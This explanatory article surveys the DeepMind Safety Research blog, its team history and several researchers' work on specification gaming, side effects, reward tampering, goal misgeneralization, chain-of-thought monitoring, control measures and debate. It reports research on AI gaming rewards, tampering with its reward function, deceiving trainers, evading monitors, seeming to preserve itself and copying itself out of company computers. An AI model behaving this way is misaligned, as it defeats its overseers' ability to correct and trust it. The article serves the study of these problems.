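# The authors of the DeepMind Safety Research blog and their careers

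## The blog and the team behind it, 2018 to 2026

DeepMind Safety Research is a blog on Medium. Researchers at DeepMind, the AI company that became Google DeepMind in 2023, have used it since September 2018 to explain their safety work. Its main subject is alignment, the problem of making an AI system try to do what its designers and users intend. Most of its authors have written with artificial general intelligence (AGI) in mind, meaning AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. They share a single Medium account. Posts usually carry their writers' names, but sometimes carry none. Most posts summarize one or two technical papers.

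Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who posts online as Vika, announced the blog on 27 September 2018 in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. In the first post, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini sorted the technical problems of AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. They expected later posts to fit broadly within those categories, though they acknowledged that the team's views would change.

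### Specification, robustness and assurance

Much of the early writing on the blog concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward function is the rule that scores its behavior. In a video game, this may be just the points on the screen, and problems arise when the agent can score points without achieving the purpose of the game. Jan Leike, who led DeepMind's agent alignment team, described a well-known case in the Future of Life Institute interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). Researchers at OpenAI had trained an agent to race a boat around a track. The agent scored by passing over buoys, and in one lagoon the buoys kept reappearing, so the boat circled there and never finished the race.

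In Ortega and Maini's terms, this is a failure of specification. They gave the example of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. They distinguished three versions of a system's purpose. The ideal specification is what the designer wishes for, the design specification is the blueprint that engineers build from, and the revealed specification is how the finished system behaves. In the boat's case, the designers wanted a fast lap, the blueprint rewarded points, and the boat went around in circles. Analytics India Magazine's *DeepMind Research Shows How To Build Safe AI Systems* explained the three specifications to a general audience.

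Robustness means that a system stays within safe limits when conditions change or when someone attacks it. For instance, a cleaning robot trained in homes without pets may do something harmful the first time it encounters a cat. Researchers call such a change in conditions distributional shift. Ortega and Maini also include under robustness adversarial inputs, which an attacker designs to cause mistakes, and unsafe exploration, where an agent tries dangerous actions while learning.

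Assurance covers how people oversee a system once it is running. It consists of monitoring, which means inspecting the system to analyze and predict its behavior, and enforcement. The simplest example of enforcement is an off switch, which is only useful if the agent has no incentive to disable it.

CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, also groups safety problems under these three headings. The categories overlap, though. An agent that disables its off switch has defeated an assurance measure, but the cause may well lie in its reward function, which would make it a specification problem too. Goal misgeneralization, a later topic of the blog, is also hard to place because the training objective is correct and the agent remains competent in a new situation, but it pursues the wrong goal.

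### The first research posts

Within two months the blog presented a research program, which Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They proposed that designers stop writing reward functions by hand and instead train a separate reward model on a user's feedback about what an agent does. The reward model learns to predict what the user would approve of, and the agent trains by reinforcement learning to score well with it. Krakovna shared the blog version in *New safety research agenda* (2018) on 20 November, the day after the researchers submitted the paper.

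The argument for the method depends on the claim that judging behavior is easier than producing it. Leike gave the example that a person who cannot do a backflip can still tell whether an agent has done one. An agent trained this way could therefore outperform its teachers, which Leike thought it could not do by imitating human behavior. He compared this to a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, made against the champion Lee Sedol and that no human would have played.

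Agents can also exploit flaws in a reward model. In the Atari game Hero, a player earns points by shooting spiders. Leike described an agent that stood close to a spider, fired, and turned so that the shot went the other way. The reward model scored the shot as if it were about to hit, but the spider survived, so the agent could repeat this indefinitely. The remedy was to have a person give feedback throughout training, so they could correct the reward model whenever the agent got stuck in such a loop.

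Leike and colleagues proposed applying reward modeling recursively to tasks too complex for a person to judge unaided. They would first use it to train assistants on the easier job of evaluation, and those assistants would then help the user judge a more capable agent. The procedure stalls if evaluation at some step turns out to be no easier than the task itself. It also assumes that the user has sound judgment. When a reader pressed this point, Leike agreed the problem was important but said it was outside the scope of the paper, which deals with one agent and one user.

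A later post, *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, is closer to the blog's usual format and summarizes two papers. *Measuring and Avoiding Side Effects Using Relative Reachability* (Krakovna, 2018) had defined a side effect as a disruption of the environment that the agent does not need to cause to reach its objective, such as a robot breaking a vase that it could have gone around. One way to discourage side effects is to subtract a penalty from the reward, and the researchers tested several versions in small simulated worlds. Some penalties led the agent to interfere with events it should have left alone, and others led it to undo its own useful work. In one world, agents penalized only for reducing their future options disabled an off switch, while agents penalized for any change in those options left it alone. The stricter penalty could also discourage changes that people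 want.

### From one safety team to ASAT

DeepMind has had an AGI safety team since 2016, according to Rohin Shah's *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* (2025). Shah was leading the team a decade after it began. In December 2019 it consisted of roughly three groups. Leike's group worked on reward modeling, another developed theories of the incentives that agents face, and a third studied how DeepMind's best agents made decisions by examining their behavior and the inside of their neural networks. Leike told the Future of Life Institute that the team deliberately took several approaches because "we don't really know what will end up panning out."

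By May 2022, when the researchers advertised for new colleagues in London, the structure had changed to include an Alignment Team and a Scalable Alignment Team. The Alignment Team looked for ways to prevent an AI system from knowingly acting against its designers' wishes. It ran many small projects, and its members could start new ones if they persuaded a manager that the work would reduce existential risk and found enough collaborators. The Scalable Alignment Team ran fewer, larger projects on language models and was building toward debate, a method in which two AI agents argue against each other before a human judge. The Alignment Team tested ideas mainly by abstract argument, which was quicker but, as the researchers admitted, gave them less useful feedback from reality.

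The two teams later became the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, or ASAT, Google DeepMind's main group for technical work on existential risk from AI. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan described the team's structure in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (20 August 2024). Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led the team, with DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg as executive sponsor. One half, AGI Alignment, included work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and on supervising very capable systems. The other half, Frontier Safety, tested models for dangerous capabilities and developed the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy for handling severe risks from its most advanced models. Dragan also led the wider safety organization, which included ASAT and a separate team for the safety training of Gemini, Google's main family of models.

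Shah and colleagues reported that the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by a further 37% in 2024 up to August, or about 90% in some twenty months. When a reader asked about headcount, one of them considered any figure between 30 and 50 defensible, depending on who is counted as part of the team. That range excludes the people working on present-day safety and adversarial robustness. The growth rates use one such definition of the team, which the same person called arbitrary.

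The leadership was the same in February 2025, when Shah described how the team chose its work. Members still picked their own projects, but had to convince Shah that each one had a plausible route to reducing risk. Shah's own views drove about half of the team's priorities, according to a guess that Shah called "a completely made up number". Over the previous year, around ten members had also supervised about 50 outside researchers, who produced about 25 papers.

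In a later interview with Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Shah said that safety teams inside companies probably do more than anyone else to determine the technical safety of AI systems. Wiblin's summary noted that Google DeepMind was then hiring less than Anthropic and OpenAI. Farquhar and Shah (2026) later announced in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that the team was recruiting in all its research areas. They named Shah as the team's leader and expected most recruits to be most productive in San Francisco or London.

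### How the subjects changed

The posts in the table mark the two ends of the story, the reinforcement learning of 2018 and the language models of the 2020s.

| Date | Post | Authors | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | Opening post (Medium) | Ortega and Maini | Specification, robustness and assurance |
| November 2018 | *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Medium) | Leike and colleagues | Learning a reward function from human feedback |
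| October 2024 | *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Medium, now also Substack) | Shah and colleagues | Dangerous capabilities, interpretability, debate |
| July 2026 | *A Summary of Recent Work* (Substack) | Shah and Farquhar | Monitoring of AI agents, alignment of current Gemini models |

In 2018 the team typically studied agents in games or grid worlds. In 2024 Shah and colleagues listed three "big bets", all concerning large models: frontier safety, interpretability and amplified oversight, which means using AI assistance so that people can judge the work of systems more capable than themselves. The earlier interest in incentives continued in research on causality. In April 2025 Google released the team's general plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google, 2025), and the team was still directing readers to it in 2026.

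In 2024 the team's interpretability work centered on sparse autoencoders, tools that break down a model's internal activity into many features that people can try to interpret. The team built improved versions and released a full set for Google's open Gemma 2 models. Shah and Farquhar (2026) reported in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the tools had mostly failed to help with practical tasks and that the team had moved most of its effort elsewhere. Some of that effort went into probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, which now form part of Gemini's defenses against misuse. Some also went into investigating suspicious behavior after the fact. In one case, a model had seemed to be trying to preserve itself, and the researchers traced the behavior to ambiguous instructions.

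Monitoring grew from a smaller topic in 2024 to a central one by 2026. Many language models write out their reasoning, the "chain of thought", before they answer. Shah and Farquhar recalled that a couple of years earlier, most people they heard from thought this text was an unfaithful record of the model's reasoning and therefore useless. The two disagreed, arguing that a model does not need the written steps on easy tasks, so the steps can be misleading without affecting the answer. But a model cannot complete a hard task without writing its reasoning down, they said, and most of the worrying forms of sabotage would be hard tasks. The team supported this with experiments in which models struggled to evade a monitor when they needed the chain of thought. The argument shows that the relevant information is in the text but, as Shah and Farquhar acknowledged, not that people can understand it.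 They also believe their work helped change opinion across the field, though this is their impression, and other organizations were making the same case.

The team's relation to Google's products has changed the most. For years its members avoided problems that were priorities for the current Gemini models, because the work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. A newer group, Deep Alignment, now works on those models directly with the Gemini teams. Among their reasons for this, Shah and Farquhar said that today's models probably resemble the later ones that will speed up AI research, so progress may carry over. They also said that if AGI arrives soon, near-future versions of Gemini may be doing that research.

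This is slightly at odds with the recruitment post from the same month. In it, Farquhar and Shah still listed a focus on much more capable future systems as a distinctive feature of the team, and they expected much of the work on current systems not to generalize. The two positions are compatible if the systems that matter most are only slightly ahead of today's, and they did say they typically target AI with roughly human-level "raw intelligence" rather than superintelligence. They also conceded that focusing on the future had probably made them late to some useful work on present models.

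### The move to Substack

The team published both July 2026 posts on a new Substack newsletter under its own name, and the researchers copied the summary to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research. The Substack also carries older material, including the 2024 summary by Shah and colleagues. That post is dated October 2024, when the Medium version came out, although it had appeared on the Alignment Forum in August.

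It is unclear whether the Medium blog is still in use or whether the Substack has replaced it. Shah and Farquhar did not mention the blog in either July post.

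## Victoria Krakovna, Tom Everitt and Ramana Kumar on flawed objectives

By April 2020, Victoria Krakovna and her colleagues had collected around 60 cases in which an AI system met its literal objective without doing what its designer wanted, including the boat that circled a lagoon for points. Nine researchers, including Krakovna, Tom Everitt and Ramana Kumar, discussed the problem that month in what became one of the blog's best-known posts. All three also worked on harder versions of the problem, in which an agent causes damage that its objective doesn't account for, or rewrites the objective itself.

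### Specification gaming

In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues took their main example from a 2017 experiment. A robot arm was supposed to learn to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the arm wasn't touching the block. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

A red block's bottom face is about one block's height above the table both when the block sits on a blue one and when it lies upside down on the table. The reward depended only on that height, so it was the same for both outcomes. Flipping a block is also much easier than gripping it, lifting it and setting it on another, so the reward gave the arm no incentive to learn the harder maneuver.

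A better reward would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. These conditions are obvious once someone has seen the flipped block, but a designer can easily forget one beforehand.

The learning algorithm worked correctly. Someone who only wanted to test algorithms could count the flip as a success, because the arm found an unexpected way to score. Krakovna and colleagues placed the flip on the same spectrum as AlphaGo's famous surprise move against Lee Sedol, and admitted that they had no objective way to separate good surprises from bad ones. They also argued that better algorithms make careful specification more important, because a strong algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weak one would miss with the same reward function.

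They traced the behavior to several sources. The boat's designers had added reward shaping, small rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. Shaping is safe if each position has a fixed value and the agent earns only the change in value as it moves. A loop then earns nothing overall, because the agent ends where it started. The boat's bonuses did not work like this, so the boat earned them again on each lap of the lagoon.

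Learning the reward from human feedback avoids some of these mistakes but brings others. In one experiment, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object fooled the human evaluator by hovering between the object and the camera. Other agents exploited bugs in a simulator. One robot that was meant to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The researchers thought the underlying mistake, a designer's false assumption about the environment, could also occur in the real world. For example, a system for managing traffic might exploit an overlooked security hole in the routing software.

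Krakovna's list combines older collections with examples that other researchers send in. It is good evidence that the problem takes many forms, but it can't be used to estimate how often the problem occurs, because people don't submit training runs in which the agent did the task as intended.

More recent evidence comes from a study of language models, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader wanted. This is a more worrying form of the behavior than the Lego arm's, because the arm had no representation of a grader. However, the experiment isolates the effect of reinforcement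 learning, and a released model would also have had safety training.

### Side effects

An objective can also fail by leaving something out. If a robot is rewarded only for carrying a box across the room, it has no reason to leave the shortest route to avoid breaking a vase in its path. In *Measuring side effects*, Krakovna (2019) contrasted this with making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A useful penalty should discourage breaking the vase but permit breaking the eggs, without a designer having to list every fragile object in advance.

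Krakovna, Kumar and others compared several such penalties in their 2019 post. A weight, which Krakovna writes as β, sets how much the penalty counts against the reward. In the version called relative reachability, the penalty measures lost options. For every possible state of the environment, the agent compares how easily it could reach that state now with how easily it could have reached it from some baseline. It counts only the losses and averages them:

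penalty = average over all states of max(0, reachability from the baseline − reachability from the current state)

To use made-up numbers, suppose that delivering the box earns 10 points and each step loses 1. The direct route takes four steps and the detour takes six, so the robot breaks the vase because that earns 6 points, while sparing it earns 4. Now suppose that half of all possible states contain an intact vase, and that the robot can reach none of them after breaking the vase. The penalty for breaking it is then about 0.5. If β is 10, the direct route earns only 1 point and the robot takes the detour, as it would with any β above 4. But if β were 30 and breaking eggs also made half of all states unreachable, a cooking robot that earned 10 points for an omelette would lose 15 for breaking the eggs, so it would do better not to break them.

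The choice of baseline also matters. The agent's starting state, though the obvious candidate, can be a poor one because the world changes by itself. In one test environment, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish toward a customer who will eat it. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* reports that two of the penalties, relative reachability and attainable utility (which tracks how well the agent could pursue other goals), led the agent to interfere when the starting state was the baseline. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent was penalized for letting the customer eat it. The interference disappeared when the agent compared the world with what would have happened if it had done nothing.

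A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to its starting state, also passed the sushi test with the bad baseline. It passed because the agent could never return to that state, so the penalty was always at its maximum and worked as a penalty for moving. An agent can therefore behave well in a test even when the method has not solved the problem the test was designed to detect.

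In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues later turned the penalty into an extra reward for remaining able to do other tasks that someone might give the agent afterwards. Breaking a vase, for example, rules out any future task that needs it. The reward again gave the agent an incentive to stop other people from doing irreversible things, so the researchers excluded future tasks that would have become impossible anyway if the agent had followed a default course, such as doing nothing.

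This work is motivated by larger risks than a broken vase. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, introduced a 2021 interview with Krakovna by pointing out that many of the disasters people fear from AI involve very large effects, such as a system taking over the world's computers. An AI that avoided all large effects its task didn't need might be safe even if nobody had fully taught it human values. The experiments are still far from that goal, because they use a small grid in which the agent can average over every possible state. An agent in a real kitchen would have to use an approximation, which could miss what people care about.

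### Reward tampering and causal influence diagrams

The Lego arm exploited a bad reward function without changing it, but a more capable agent might change it. Every objective exists physically somewhere, as code on a computer or as preferences in someone's head, so an agent that acts in the real world may be able to alter it.

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (2019), Everitt, Kumar and Hutter built a small game to study reward tampering. The agent moves rocks and diamonds to a goal area. Words on the board determine which of the two earns reward, an idea borrowed from the puzzle game Baba Is You, and the agent can push these words. The user wants diamonds, and at the start diamonds earn the reward. But there are more rocks than diamonds, so the agent earns most by first pushing a word to make rocks count and then collecting rocks.

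Everitt analyzes such situations with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of decisions, chance events and rewards. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. A small diagram of the game has two routes from the agent's first action to its later reward:

- action → objects in the goal area → later reward
- action → reward rule → later reward

The designers want the agent to use the first route, not the second, which is tampering. In general, an agent can have an incentive to control something only if arrows lead from its decision to that thing and from there to its reward. The reward rule in the game meets this condition. Without an arrow from the action to the rule, the agent couldn't change the rule, and without one from the rule to the later reward, it would gain nothing by changing it.

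Everitt, Ryan Carey and colleagues later proved that graphical tests of this kind are sound and complete for four kinds of incentive, according to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. Soundness means that if the test finds no incentive, none exists, whatever numbers one attaches to the arrows. Completeness means that if the test finds a route, some set of numbers produces the incentive, but in a particular case tampering might still not be worthwhile.

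Encrypting or isolating the reward function might remove the first arrow of the tampering route, but Everitt and colleagues doubted that this would hold against an agent capable enough to get around most defenses. They removed the other arrow instead. Their agent can consult the reward function directly, and it uses the current rule to judge every future it considers. When it evaluates a plan to push the word and collect rocks, it scores the rocks by the current rule, under which they are worth nothing. The researchers call this current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. The agent would still benefit if the current rule were different, but its actions can't change what the rule already is.

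In the experiment, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent soon discovered the tampering strategy. It collected more reward than the current-RF agent but did far worse at gathering diamonds, so judging by reward alone would have favored the wrong agent. The current-RF agent was safer, but if it pushed the word by mistake, it began to collect rocks, because the current rule now rewarded them.

Planning several steps ahead adds a further complication. If an agent expects to follow whatever rule is in force tomorrow, then tomorrow's rule affects how well it will do by today's rule. The agent therefore has a reason to protect today's rule, and may resist a user who wants to correct it. An agent that plans as though it will always follow today's rule doesn't have this reason, but it may start plans that it later abandons.

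The accompanying paper, *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, also covers RF-input tampering, in which the agent corrupts the information that the rule receives rather than the rule itself. For example, it might hold a picture of a diamond in front of its camera. The remedy is to have the agent score plans by what it believes about the world rather than by what its sensors will show.

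These remedies depend on the diagram being right. If the designer leaves out a way the agent can affect the reward, the analysis won't show it. The remedies also assume that the agent can consult its reward function and predict the results of its plans. Everitt and colleagues thought most algorithms that plan with a model of the environment could be adapted fairly easily, but that algorithms without a model would be harder to change.

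Another difficulty arises when a person provides the reward, because the agent may influence that person. In October 2020 Kumar and Jonathan Uesato shared drafts on this problem. In their method, decoupled approval, the person gives feedback on one action while the agent takes another, chosen independently. If the action taken corrupts the feedback, the corruption does not favor that action over others.

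Google DeepMind researchers described a related approach in *MONA* (2025). Ordinary reinforcement learning can reinforce an early action for setting up an exploit many steps later. Under MONA, the agent learns only from immediate or near-term reward, and an overseer supplies part of that reward by judging how useful each action is likely to be later. In the diagram, this removes the arrows from an action to distant rewards. The agent can still fool the overseer with a single bad action, and it may miss good long-term plans whose value the overseer doesn't recognize.

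### What counts as an agent

To draw a causal influence diagram, someone must first decide which parts of a system are agents. That is easy for a game-playing program but harder for a language model or a company. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar, Everitt and colleagues offered a test, defining agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions influenced the world differently.

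Suppose a mouse runs to the right because there is cheese there. An experimenter moves the cheese to the left and gives the mouse time to learn. If it now runs left, its behavior depended on the consequences. A ball rolling to the right would keep going wherever the cheese was. The researchers turned this test into a procedure that changes one relationship in a system at a time, records which others change in response, and uses the results to identify which parts of the system are decisions and goals.

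The procedure requires an experimenter to make all those changes and observe the results, which may be impractical for a large deployed system. It also requires a suitable choice of variables, because two people who describe the same system with different variables may find different causal relationships and so disagree about whether it contains an agent.

Everitt's later work concerns what a capable agent must know. The website of his working group, Causal Incentives, lists a 2024 theorem by Jonathan Richens and Everitt that an agent needs a causal model of its environment to stay competent when conditions shift. Everitt also co-wrote *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can recover the model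 from the agent's choices.

In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets. Suppose the observer wants to know how often pressing a lever opens a door. The observer gives the agent the goal of pressing the lever 100 times and having the door open either at most 30 times or more than 30 times. The agent has to commit to one option with its first move. The observer then raises the threshold. If the agent switches options at around 70, it behaves as though the lever works about 70% of the time. The possible error in this estimate shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of presses.

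The theorem assumes that the environment is finite, that its rules stay fixed, and that the agent can observe all of it and get from any state to any other. The agent must also come reasonably close to the best possible performance on all the goals in question. Real systems meet these conditions only approximately. The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals, and these agents can succeed without such a model. It also doesn't imply that the model is stored in a form people could read.

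The result does bear on tampering, because Everitt, Kumar and Hutter had written in 2019 that an agent can learn to tamper if its model predicts what tampering would achieve. If a general agent must have an accurate model, and its reward process is part of the environment it has mastered, then designers can't count on it not knowing that it could tamper, and would have to remove the incentive.

### Careers

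Krakovna earned a doctorate in statistics at Harvard and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks from technology. She was already a research scientist at DeepMind when the blog began, and was still listed at Google DeepMind in June 2026. In a profile for MATS, a program in which established researchers mentor newcomers to AI safety, she says she works on the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, testing whether models scheme against their users and how people can keep control of them if they do.

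Everitt studied at Stockholm University and then wrote his doctorate at the Australian National University under Marcus Hutter, with whom he later wrote about reward tampering. An old Lifeboat Foundation biography shows that he was working on the subject as a student. It lists a paper on how to avoid "wireheading", in which an agent seizes control of its own reward signal, and another on agents that modify their own goals. In Stockholm University's *He became an AI researcher*, he calls research at DeepMind his dream job.

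In late 2020 Everitt and Carey, who was then at FHI, founded the working group on causal incentives, with other members from Oxford and the University of Toronto. The following year, *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, reported several new results. Everitt describes himself as a research scientist at DeepMind in an undated online description. The most recent dated record, the world-models paper of June 2025, gives his affiliation as Google DeepMind.

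Kumar came to AI safety from formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software behaves correctly. He began a doctorate in computer science at Cambridge in 2011, according to Gates Cambridge, the scholarship program that funded him. There he, Myreen and colleagues wrote *CakeML*, with Kumar as first author. The paper presents an implementation of the programming language ML and proves that it prints only results that the language's definition allows. The 2019 post on tampering has a similar aim. It argues for clear design principles so that "we don't have to guess which agents are safe."

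Kumar has since left DeepMind and returned to verification. The date of his move is undocumented, but he was still publishing with DeepMind colleagues on the Alignment Forum in November 2022. By July 2024 he was presenting his own project, *Verifereum* (Kumar, 2024), which aims to prove the correctness of programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. He considered these programs a good subject for proof because they are small, often hold large sums of money and are hard to change after release. He mentioned that he might start a company, which suggests that he had already left DeepMind.

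The team behind Vyper, a language for writing Ethereum programs, set up the Foundation for Verified Software in 2026. The foundation lists Kumar as a board member and its formal verification lead, and calls him a former DeepMind researcher. Romanutti (2026) described the new foundation's main aim as formal verification with the help of AI in *This Is Fine (Until the Grant Runs Out)*, a February post for the Ethereum Foundation.

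## Rohin Shah and Zac Kenton on learned goals and the AGI safety plan

Krakovna, Everitt and Kumar mostly studied objectives that were wrong or incomplete. But an AI system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct objective and pursue it competently in new situations. Shah, Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Zac Kenton called this goal misgeneralization in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (2022), a post on DeepMind's main website.

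### Goal misgeneralization

Their main example is a simulated world with colored spheres, which an agent has to visit in a particular order. During training, the agent shared this world with an expert that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned that following the expert earned reward. After training, the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following it, even though it could observe that its reward was negative. Nobody had designed the example to fail this way. It came out of DeepMind's earlier research on cultural transmission, in which agents learn from others around them.

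The reward function was correct throughout, rewarding the right order in training and penalizing the wrong order afterwards. But in training, an agent trying to visit the spheres in order would have taken the same route and earned the same reward as one trying to follow its partner, so the reward did not favor the intended goal. The two goals led to different routes only after training, when penalties no longer shaped the agent's behavior.

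In specification gaming, by contrast, the reward function itself is wrong. The robot arm that flipped a Lego block earned as much reward as if it had stacked the block, so its score looked fine. The agent in the sphere world scored badly, so anyone who checked its score could have seen the problem. A better reward function would have fixed the arm's behavior, but the agent needed different training, for instance with partners that were sometimes wrong.

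The two failures can also occur together. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), designers may specify a goal imperfectly, and the system may then generalize it badly.

Goal misgeneralization also occurs outside reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had two unknown variables, and the model had to ask for their values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When an expression had none, it still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?" Every example had included a question, so they all fitted "always ask something" as well as "ask for what you don't know".

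A redundant question does little harm, but the researchers were worried about a more capable system. They imagined two versions of AGI, one that does what its designers intend and another that has a different goal but is smart enough to know that its designers will penalize it for showing it. Both behave well in training, so rewarding good behavior can't distinguish them. This argument shows that training could produce a deceptive system, but not that it probably would. The agents in the experiments weren't hiding anything, and Shah and colleagues asked for more research on how often misgeneralization happens in practice.

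### The 2025 safety plan

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) covers this problem as one part of Google DeepMind's much larger plan to prevent severe harm, meaning incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity. Krakovna, Everitt and Kenton were among the 30 authors. The Medium blog posted a copy of the extended abstract on 8 April 2025.

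For most risks, the researchers thought a company should release a technology in stages, watch for problems and fix them. It can't do this with severe harm, because the first incident may already be a disaster. It has to prepare before it has clear evidence of what future systems can do. They divided the risks into four areas:

| Area | How the harm arises | Treatment in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately directs an AI to cause harm, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure | Covered |
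| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend | Covered |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without realizing it, for example by overloading a power line that needs maintenance | Left out, because ordinary testing and safety engineering should work |
| Structural risks | Many people, organizations and AI systems interact, and no single one is at fault | Left out, because the remedies are often new norms or institutions |

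The plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment because in both, an adversary, either a person or the AI itself, looks for ways around safeguards. The areas can overlap. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company's computers.

To guard against misuse, the company first tests whether a model has dangerous capabilities. If it does, the company trains it to refuse harmful requests, monitors its use, limits who can use its riskiest abilities, and protects its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft. A separate team then tries to break these defenses. This team gets advantages, such as full knowledge of how the defenses work, because real attackers may put in more effort.

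The plan has two lines of defense against misalignment. The first is to train a model that has the right goals, using amplified oversight and robust training, which extends that oversight to a wider range of situations. In robust training, the plan's main answer to goal misgeneralization, developers look for cases where the model fails and train on those as well. Shah and colleagues acknowledged that it is unclear how to show that training has covered enough of the situations a system might meet.

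The second line of defense is designed on the assumption that training has failed. The company restricts the model's permissions and records what it does, as it would with an employee it doesn't trust. A monitor that uses little compute checks all the model's outputs and passes suspicious ones to a more capable monitor that uses more. The researchers warned against also using a monitor to train the model, since the model might learn to hide bad behavior instead of stopping it.

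Interpretability was supposed to strengthen both lines, but the team had just had a setback in that research. On 26 March 2025, Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including Shah, reported on the DeepMind Safety Research blog that they had made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority after negative results on practical tasks.

### The assumption of gradual progress

The plan rests on several assumptions about how AI will develop. Shah and colleagues expected the current way of building AI to continue, and saw no fundamental barrier to AI surpassing human abilities. They found it plausible that powerful systems would arrive by 2030 and that AI would then speed up AI research. They also assumed that capabilities wouldn't make large, sudden jumps if computing power and research effort increased gradually. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time if AI supplies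 the research effort.

Gradual progress matters most to the plan because it lets the team test its methods on each generation of models and correct them before the next. It also lets the team leave the novel risks of superintelligence for later, so the plan is written for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Google's Safety Plan*, praised the company for stating its assumptions but didn't think it was safe to assume gradual progress. He argued that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had already looked like fairly abrupt advances from the outside. Even if ability grows smoothly, behavior may change suddenly, because some strategies become worthwhile only once a system is good enough to carry them out. He accepted that most planning could assume gradual progress, but wanted at least a rough plan for a sudden jump.

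Shah and colleagues partly anticipated this. As Mowshowitz noted, they called such threshold effects the strongest argument against their assumption. They also conceded that if AI went in one step from chatbots to replacing all human economic activity, they would very likely have missed some major problem. But this concession does not provide the emergency plan Mowshowitz asked for.

Mowshowitz also objected that the company was really relying on future AI systems to solve alignment for it. The researchers described automation as a way to speed up their work, not as its main aim, though they expected AI to take on more safety research if progress accelerated. He also expected amplified oversight to fail once AI systems became capable enough. Kenton had already led a large test of one version of that method.

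### Kenton and debate

Kenton came to DeepMind from theoretical physics. He co-wrote the 2020 post on specification gaming with eight others, and was later the first author of *Discovering Agents*. In April 2025 he was at Google DeepMind and a core contributor to its AGI safety plan.

His work on debate builds on a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, in which two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers before a less capable judge. The method rewards the debaters for winning and doesn't require them to be honest to begin with. The hope is that the honest debater will win, because a liar has to defend the lie against an opponent able to expose it. Theorists have proved versions of this under simplifying assumptions, but the proofs don't settle whether real models behave this way.

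Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on 128 questions from each of nine question sets. Every question had two possible answers. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the same model or weaker ones judged. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer while the judge questions it, and with direct answering, in which the judge gets no help.

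Debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy on every kind of task. However, the researchers had assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, and they admitted that this probably made consultancy easy to beat.

Debate compared less favorably with direct answering. In some tasks only the debaters could read an article containing the answer, and they could show the judge verified quotations from it. Debate helped all but the weakest judge on these tasks, but judges did better still when they could read the article themselves. In mathematics, logic and similar tasks, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage, and it made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate than when it answered alone.

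The results were more encouraging when the AI argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. It chose correctly on 88% of the questions with an article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images. In consultancy, judges tended to believe the AI whether it was right or wrong. In debate, they noticed its mistakes much more often but were also somewhat less likely to accept its correct answers. This matters for training because a judge who accepts a model's mistakes will reinforce them.

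Kenton and colleagues called the results only weakly promising. They hadn't trained any models to debate, which is how the method's supporters intend it to be used. The judges were AI models, not people, and developers had already trained the debaters to be honest, which may have made them less effective at lying. The judges may also have had too little practice, because models learn to answer questions directly but rarely to judge arguments. The researchers suggested training judges for that task.

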